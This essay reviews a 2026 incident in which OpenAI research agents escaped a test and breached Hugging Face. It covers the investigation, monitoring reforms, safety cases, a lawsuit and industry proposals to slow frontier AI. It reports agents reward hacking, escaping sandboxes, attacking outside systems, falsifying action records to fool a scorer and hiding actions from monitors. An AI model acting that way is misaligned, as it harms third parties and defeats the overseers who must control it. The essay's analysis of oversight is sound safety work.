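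OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents were open about their plans. However, OpenAI designed the expanded system after studying this attack, so the system may miss a different one.

The people on duty also failed. In June they were humans on the loop, with the power to step in, but they had no rule that agents' attempts to escape should end a test. They seem to have treated the trouble as damage to a computer service, and repairing the service did not change the agents' tendency to attack it.

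That tendency came partly from training. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks and reward it for success. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that had to make a social media post show a particular time, but had no tool for setting it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. This kind of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Agents also shared forbidden information with each other much more often.

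Staff missed warnings in May, which made this worse. OpenAI says it trained the main research model during the period when agents had the message board and unintended internet access, so the model could learn from both. If the team that noticed the messages had been able to halt the training, OpenAI might have prevented both the habit and the attack. The human failure therefore seems the most serious of the four, because isolation and monitoring will sometimes fail, and a company can recover only if someone then stops the work.

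OpenAI fairly points out that its customers were using a safer product. In its later tests, the models were over a hundred times less likely to attack surrounding infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it checked. In July, the company was already using the reviewer to protect its customers, but not to supervise its most dangerous experiments.

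### An outside investigation in six days

The outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. The company first gave them two days at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long.

There was too much material for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the reading and checked samples themselves. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and it made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but said they could not rule that out.

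The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because the investigators had nearly the whole message board and traced samples of its messages to the agents that wrote them. Their explanation of the motive is less certain, because it rests partly on passages that an AI model selected and summarised. They also could not question the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

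OpenAI also limited what Wijk and colleagues could investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the official period began on 26 June, but nearly all their records came from that week in July. They therefore could not judge how OpenAI's staff responded, the training that produced the behaviour or the safeguards. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important beyond what they noted in the text. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

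Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for its openness, and admitted that they had weighed their wording partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. One reader on LessWrong wanted AI investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that American air crash investigators have. METR also asks for more than it received in July. It wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

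### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI said on 18 August that it stopped running its frontier models on its research computers for work that involved executing code immediately after the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives another reason besides the attack, which was early evidence that the coming Astra model might be rated Critical for cyberattacks.

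OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and the models' behaviour. It said the security work had been very costly for its research and had greatly delayed it.

OpenAI also widened its monitoring. It aims to have automated monitors read the reasoning and actions of every model connected to tools. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes another layer, in which classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or word fragment. If the classifiers find something suspicious, more powerful AI systems investigate.

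The most important change is that OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a most-severe alert is a false alarm. The system pages them about these alerts at any hour. In June, the test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. Frequent false alarms could still wear staff down, as permission prompts do with programmers, and OpenAI has not said how many it expects.

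These changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

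During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environment. They succeeded, finding unknown software flaws, ways to communicate and routes to the internet, all of which OpenAI repaired. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying afterward that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. That does not rule out escapes that take more effort. A day before that statement, METR and Redwood had reported a flaw from a separate pilot inside the company that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed that flaw too, but the two groups had not verified the fix.

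### What a safety case would have to show

OpenAI repaired its defences during both pauses, after agents had got past them. A safety case would require the company to provide evidence beforehand that its defences were good enough. Developers have mostly discussed safety cases for releasing or using a model, but the July attack is a reason to require one before a large training run or a dangerous test.

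Had OpenAI needed a safety case to restart its hacking tests on 7 July, it would have had to support claims like these:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot leave the test environment | Skilled people and AI agents try to get out and fail | Agents had reached the internet in May |
| Monitors will notice an attempt quickly | Staff plant escape attempts and count how many the monitors catch | Agents kept administrator control of a service for nine days before staff found out |
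| Somebody will stop the test in time | Drills measure how long a shutdown takes | Staff saw agents misusing the service and let the test go on |
| The model rarely tries to escape | The model behaves well in realistic tests, including impossible tasks | Agents had been trying since at least May |

An honest writer could not have supported any of the four claims. A safety case does not need to prove every claim, since strong isolation could make up for a model that often tries to escape. But the writer has to explain why the remaining protections are enough and what finding would show that the argument is wrong.

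Writing such a case is harder before training than before release, because nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. The company has to argue from smaller models and set points during training for further checks. OpenAI's use of smaller runs in August followed the same reasoning.

A safety case also depends on who writes it and who judges it. In July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know what another team had seen in May, so they might have signed a reassuring safety case in good faith. A reviewer with access to all the teams and the power to refuse approval could have helped. OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, but if the managers who want a training run also approve its safety case, the review may become a formality.

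### Why monitors need readable reasoning

Most of OpenAI's new monitoring relies on models writing out their reasoning step by step before they act, which OpenAI has built models to do since late 2024. The models do this because it makes them better at hard problems, but it also lets a monitor see what a model is planning. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* quotes a description of this as a "happy coincidence".

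The July agents show how much an agent's reasoning can reveal. They tried to falsify the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, where they discussed the deception openly. An agent that downloads a file might be fetching a tool for its task or looking for a way to cheat, and the action looks the same in both cases. A monitor can tell them apart if it can read reasoning such as "this will help us fool the scorer".

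If a new design does more of its reasoning in numbers that people cannot read, the monitor must infer the model's purpose from its actions alone, and may not recognise an attack until the damage has begun. Classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity could partly compensate, but they detect patterns they were trained to detect, whereas a person can understand an unfamiliar plan written in plain English.

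OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses a design that improves its performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. After a September press report about the design, OpenAI searched internally for a leak. On 1 October it fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

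Korbak wrote that he had warned for months that "we’re losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think", and that he believed he lost his job because of this (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints his post). OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and denies firing them for raising safety concerns. Some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to an outside researcher, which makes it harder for either side to prove its account. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had done wrong.

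There is less disagreement on the technical question than the firings suggest. OpenAI's research leaders told the Journal that they agreed on the need to keep frontier models' reasoning open to monitoring, and that this required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. But a company that gives up a more powerful design to keep its models' reasoning readable could fall behind one that does not.

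### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the agents' attacks. Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety and creating a public nuisance. He wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI pay for its violations.

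The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests, according to NPR. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. NPR does not explain what the state counts as one incident, so a brief visit to a forbidden website and the attack by 700 agents could each count once. Both might qualify as loss of control under the European Union's broad definition, but neither would under Bengio and colleagues' stricter one, because OpenAI could regain control without extreme cost.

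The state also objects to what OpenAI did not disclose. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. Reuters found that OpenAI and other companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. On 16 September OpenAI promised to lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain". By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

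Delay can also cause confusion. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, and the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General said in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the company had "released" the experimental model. OpenAI had never released it, and the attack happened during internal testing, which rules about releases would not have covered.

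OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it would keep sharing information with the attorney general. It had earlier called the attack "unprecedented". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling it "entirely foreseeable". These descriptions can both be true, because nobody had seen agents attack a company on this scale before, but OpenAI's staff had watched smaller versions of the same behaviour for weeks.

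That makes OpenAI's own timeline the best evidence for the state's claim that the company's oversight was inadequate. Whether OpenAI broke consumer protection law is a separate question that depends on what it told the public. The state has also accused OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up. The court has not yet examined any of these claims.

### Incidents at other companies

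OpenAI is right that others have had similar trouble. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have found that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's first announcement, which may have prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

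The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Wijk and colleagues also mention improvised message boards among other companies' agents. These numbers can't be used to determine which company is the most careless, because companies that search their records thoroughly will find more incidents. OpenAI's 80 incidents and Anthropic's three breaches are also counts of different things.

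OpenAI paused training in August and September because its agents had escaped, and resumed after repairing its defences. Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's pause in November, though he had cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow the whole industry.

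## The 2026 call by AI companies' own leaders to slow down

Dario Amodei had warned about the dangers of AI for years before he asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack. In November he proposed a legal limit on how soon a new AI model may help build the next one. Sam Altman supported much of this. Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, and President Trump refused to slow AI development.

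### From January to September

In January, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described a coming AI that could do anything a person can do at a computer, for weeks at a time and more skillfully than the most capable humans. He wrote that AI would "test who we are as a species". Fortune (2026) noted that he had warned for years about weapons, job losses and AI escaping human control. In a passage that the engineer Glenn Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. He still thought it untenable to stop the technology or slow it much, because others would continue.

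In June, Amodei asked for regulation rather than a slowdown. He proposed that outside experts test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model only over these dangers. He thought AI might soon need stricter rules, as nuclear materials do, but he didn't want policymakers to impose them before the evidence supported them.

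Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published the same month, reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic acknowledged that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

In July, *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, and a senior executive of Google DeepMind. They wanted the option to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. They said nobody had that option because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking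 Machines, added that companies should start designing such tools without waiting for the government.

The letter started a debate about when slowing down would be wise. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people grew far more alarmed as details of the Hugging Face attack came out.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, so he had a financial reason to stay quiet, like Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI two years earlier. That makes his sincerity hard to doubt, though it isn't evidence that his prediction is accurate. Amodei published his call to slow down within days of the resignation.

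### The argument of September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, gave three main reasons for slowing down:

1. AI now speeds up AI research, so its capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand and control them.
2. A group of misaligned agents has already attacked outsiders. A more capable group with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.
3. Researchers can now make good use of extra time, because current models are advanced enough to teach them how alignment fails.

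He concluded that companies should keep training their models but improve them more slowly. This conclusion also depends on the assumption that a slowdown would not let someone less careful take the lead.

The first reason has the best evidence. METR, the non-profit whose staff helped to investigate the July attack, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, puts the range of this estimate at 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that about 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

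Anthropic's safety framework sets a capability threshold at a doubling of the overall pace of progress, so the estimate is close to a level that the company considers dangerous. However, METR measured only progress on well-specified tasks, and most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers, not working alone. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

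On the second point, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This would go far beyond what happened in July, when the agents were mainly trying to find out how an automated scorer worked and had no obvious use for the whole internet. But they broke into a company that had nothing to do with their task, and more capable agents could do much more harm while pursuing an equally narrow goal.

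A critic could also say that OpenAI needed better supervision rather than slower progress, since its staff had seen warning signs for weeks. Amodei answers that companies need time to improve their safeguards, and OpenAI did stop training while it repaired its own.

The third reason explains why Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 but wants a slowdown now. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or significantly deceive people, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

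Amodei is probably right that alignment researchers would have learned little from six more months with GPT-4. But the pause letter also asked for time to write shared safety rules, arrange outside audits and set up regulators. None of that required more advanced models, and he now asks for much of it himself. His reasoning could also justify putting off a slowdown again, because next year's models will be even more informative. To answer this objection, he has to show that waiting another year would be too late, so his case depends heavily on the speed of AI research.

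### Three steps and five principles

Amodei proposed three steps in September, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
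3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

He considered the first step essential to the other two, because nobody can trust a promise to go slowly without seeing inside the company. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei reported that embedded evaluators had started work and turned to what the law should require. He listed five principles:

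1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the dangers of their models, and independent auditors check the assessments.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or a licensed outside body tests the models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The voluntary step of September becomes a legal duty.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies wait before using a new model to build the next.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Capabilities across the industry advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

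According to Tech Trenches, the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. A government agency would set thresholds and could block a model that crossed one without matching safeguards. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with the law.

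Mowshowitz supports the first two principles but doubts they would have much effect. Major companies already test their models and publish risk reports, and he doesn't see how a rule about such reports could prevent a reluctant company from complying only on paper. He cites Anthropic's separate framework for California's law as a warning. Giving the government power to block models would partly address his concern, because an agency could then act on a bad report.

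### A waiting period before a model helps to build the next

Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Amodei points out that AI companies have used models for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme is what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model would build its successor, and that one would build another, without any person taking part or understanding the process. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it.

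His legal limit would fall between the two. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the proposal in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). It would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could make the period much longer.

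Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. It may use the model for safety work during that time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

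A wait of a few weeks hardly matters while each generation takes many months to build. It matters more as the cycle gets shorter, because it limits how many times a year a model can help build a better successor. The table shows this limit and the most time each wait could add over six generations.

| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Most time added over six generations |
|---|---|---|
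| None | No limit | None |
| 14 days, as at Anthropic | 26 | 84 days |
| 60 days, the lower figure proposed for the law | 6 | 360 days |
| 90 days, the upper figure | 4 | 540 days |

The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. If a new model made their work 1.5 times as fast, 14 days of work with the old model would take about nine days with the new one, so a 14-day wait would delay them by only about five days. A 90-day wait would delay them by 30.

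Anthropic's 14-day wait would therefore slow its research very little at the current pace. But it gives people time to examine a model before that model influences the next one, and it lets the company test whether it can keep a new model out of certain research. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow research substantially if AI began to build its successors within weeks, the situation Amodei fears.

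Capability research will be hard to distinguish from safety research. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also a better research assistant. A company could also release a series of slightly improved models, none of which counted as significantly more capable than the last. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work, but Tech Trenches objects that he does not say who will check Anthropic's 14 days or whether anyone will publish a record of how the company used the model.

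### Anthropic's six-week delay

Postponing Anthropic's next model is a larger sacrifice than the 14 days. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Global News reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also delayed full internal use of another frontier model.

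Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But outsiders cannot measure the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, they never saw the original date and will not see the day training starts.

The best outside evidence that the delay is real comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Anthropic could face legal action for misleading investors in a prospectus, so it had good reason to be accurate. The prospectus listed the delay as a commercial risk, and five weeks later Amodei presented it as an example for the industry, which is compatible with the prospectus's description.

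### How other leaders responded

Altman agreed in September that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, ANI reported. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), he warned in a 14 September post about loss of control and the concentration of power, and repeated the message about human control at the UN Security Council later that month.

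In a DealBook interview with *The New York Times* on 18 November, Sam Altman called handing control to AI a "terrible idea" and said people in Silicon Valley increasingly discuss or even advocate it (EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). He thought people could hand over control by accident or by design. If companies treated the next four years like the last four, he added, "I think that would be very bad" (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

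On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. Under their proposal, companies could raise the limits as they grew more confident in their safety methods. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to say the same.

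Amodei mainly wants enough time to make powerful systems safe. Altman goes further in one respect, suggesting that some systems may be too intelligent to build even if they are safe in every way people can test. Altman described his proposal on X as "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis had already supported being able to slow down, according to a Google researcher's comment on the employees' letter. But Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

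Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. His position is consistent, since a company can hold back a dangerous model without an industry-wide agreement, but it offers no protection against a company that chooses to release one.

Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI. His government still carried out a small part of Amodei's third step. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding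 after an accident, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

### OpenAI's proposed measure of pace

Altman complained in 2023 that the pause letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tried to provide some by proposing that companies measure their progress using perplexity. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text it has not seen.

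If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens, this is

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the last one is for token *N*. A lower score means better predictions. The scores and abilities in the table are from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The third column converts the scores into a typical probability (the geometric mean), assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

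| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Models to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction therefore accompanied very large changes in ability. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. He wants companies to agree on a score that none of them will pass until they reach a particular milestone in monitoring their models, such as a successor to reading the models' written reasoning. He thinks this is urgent because AI-assisted research could bring a rush of advances in pretraining as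 soon as 2027.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a commenter who prefers it to computing power because companies increasingly get better models from the same number of chips. Unlike a cap on computing power, a cap on perplexity would account for that progress.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate. Microsoft's AI chief said that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Companies split words into tokens differently and test their models on different texts, so they would have to agree on a common test. If the common text leaked into a model's training data, the model would look better than it was.

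Perplexity also captures little of what developers do to a model after pretraining. OpenAI had trained the main model in the July attack to be very persistent, and two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in persistence. Pachocki allows for this by proposing limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", but he set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also left open what the milestone would be, how to measure it and who would verify it.

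### Objections to pacing

Some critics suspect a commercial motive. Amodei published his first call to slow down six weeks before Anthropic filed its public prospectus, and his second eleven days after its shares began trading. Tech Trenches describes a longer pattern of Anthropic issuing warnings close to product launches or share sales, though its writer concedes that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate. Anthropic also launches products and raises money so often that almost any date would be close to one or the other.

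Anthropic's shares rose by about 10 per cent on 30 November. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the essay, though it could mean that they saw the delay as cheap advertising.

Others think the rules would favour the companies that already lead. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that only rich companies could afford the lawyers, so they would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also thought Amodei had written pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling officials who could switch it off. The analyst Ben Thompson had called the September proposal unrealistic and mostly geared to political control of AI.

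Small companies would be exempt until they approached the frontier, but would then face the same costs as Anthropic with much less money. The waiting period, by contrast, would most hurt the company whose new model is furthest ahead. The worry about officials is harder to dismiss after the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. In June Amodei had asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and any law that lets an agency block models would need them.

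China is the most serious practical difficulty. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If only American companies had to wait 60 to 90 days with each generation of models, the delay over three generations could add up to six to nine months, which could be most or all of their lead. Amodei replies that the United States can slow China down by other means, and supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and related technology. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself. Their replies are reasonable for a short wait, but the longer the wait, the more they depend on effective export controls or an agreement with China.

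American antitrust law could also be an obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, even with good intentions. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. His November proposal largely avoids the problem, because each company would be obeying a law rather than a private agreement. The common limits that Pachocki wants carry more legal risk unless a government approves them.

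Häggström makes the opposite criticism, that slowing down is far too little. In September he compared AI developers to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. After the second essay he changed the slower speed to 85. He calculated that if Anthropic lost control of its models after six more generations, the 14-day waits would give humanity at most 84 extra days. He wants the company to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a position that supporters abbreviate to SURA.

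If Häggström is right that continuing will probably end in catastrophe, it makes little sense to argue over 14 or 90 days. Amodei believes careful developers can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would notice if he were wrong. This gap is the weakest part of Amodei's position, because the benefits of AI and the danger from authoritarian states are good reasons to continue only if somebody can build it safely.

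Häggström also asks why Anthropic does not adopt the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei recommends for everyone. The likely reason is competition. In the example above, waiting that long would delay each generation by 20 to 30 days, which matters a lot when rivals are only a few months behind. But Anthropic would be in a better position to ask Congress for a 60-day wait if it had tried one itself.

### What the companies did

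Besides stopping its most capable models for 11 days, OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today. Yet the day after Altman called for limits on superintelligence, he told an audience at Amazon's cloud conference that progress would accelerate again in 2027. He said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe (Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026)). He did not suggest that OpenAI expected to slow down, though a company can build such models and still support limits.

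Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November. It also lobbied for a weaker law than the one he later described in public. Tech Trenches cites an October Politico report on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The draft let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Two days after the report, a member of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would revise that provision. Amodei's later support for stronger state laws may therefore be partly a response to the criticism.

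Anthropic's spending also points towards faster development. In November 2025 it announced plans to spend $50 billion on American data centres and promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. It made those commitments before Amodei called for a slowdown, and it needs computers for safety research and existing customers as well as for new models. But that much computing power, together with the money from its recent share sales, gives it the means to speed up again whenever it chooses.

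Automated research is the clearest test, because Amodei considers it the main reason to slow down. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. The waiting period only keeps the newest model out of capability research for two weeks, while older models continue, so it does not reduce that share.

If Anthropic's models improve twice as fast as before, a year with a six-week stop still contains 46 weeks of work, equal to 92 weeks at the old pace. At 1.3 times the old pace, the low end of METR's range, those 46 weeks equal about 60. This rough calculation exaggerates the slowdown because it assumes all work stopped, while Anthropic postponed only one training run and continued its other work. The company has therefore given up some of its recent acceleration, but it is probably still moving faster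 than it did before Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

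## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as the first of three steps in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too. By mid-November both companies had admitted evaluators or signed agreements to do so. Anthropic gave one team broad access and the right to publish, while OpenAI gave four teams much narrower assignments.

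### Why a company's own report is not enough

A company that reports on its own models chooses what to test, how to interpret the results and what to publish. Even an honest company can fail to examine its own argument critically enough. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated AI research was low, based partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR (2026) reviewed that section and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind.

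Outsiders can also test a finished model, but this misses a lot. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack. That seems right, because the main model was unreleased and OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after seeing agents misbehave.

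### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the Accord as saying that companies should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Associated Press reported that the Accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

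The wording on auditors leaves open who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether the public learns the result. A company could arguably comply by hiring a consultancy to review its paperwork once a year.

The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, and praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing". A state attorney general might still be able to use the Accord against a company that signed it and then ignored it. California is suing OpenAI partly for misleading the public about safety.

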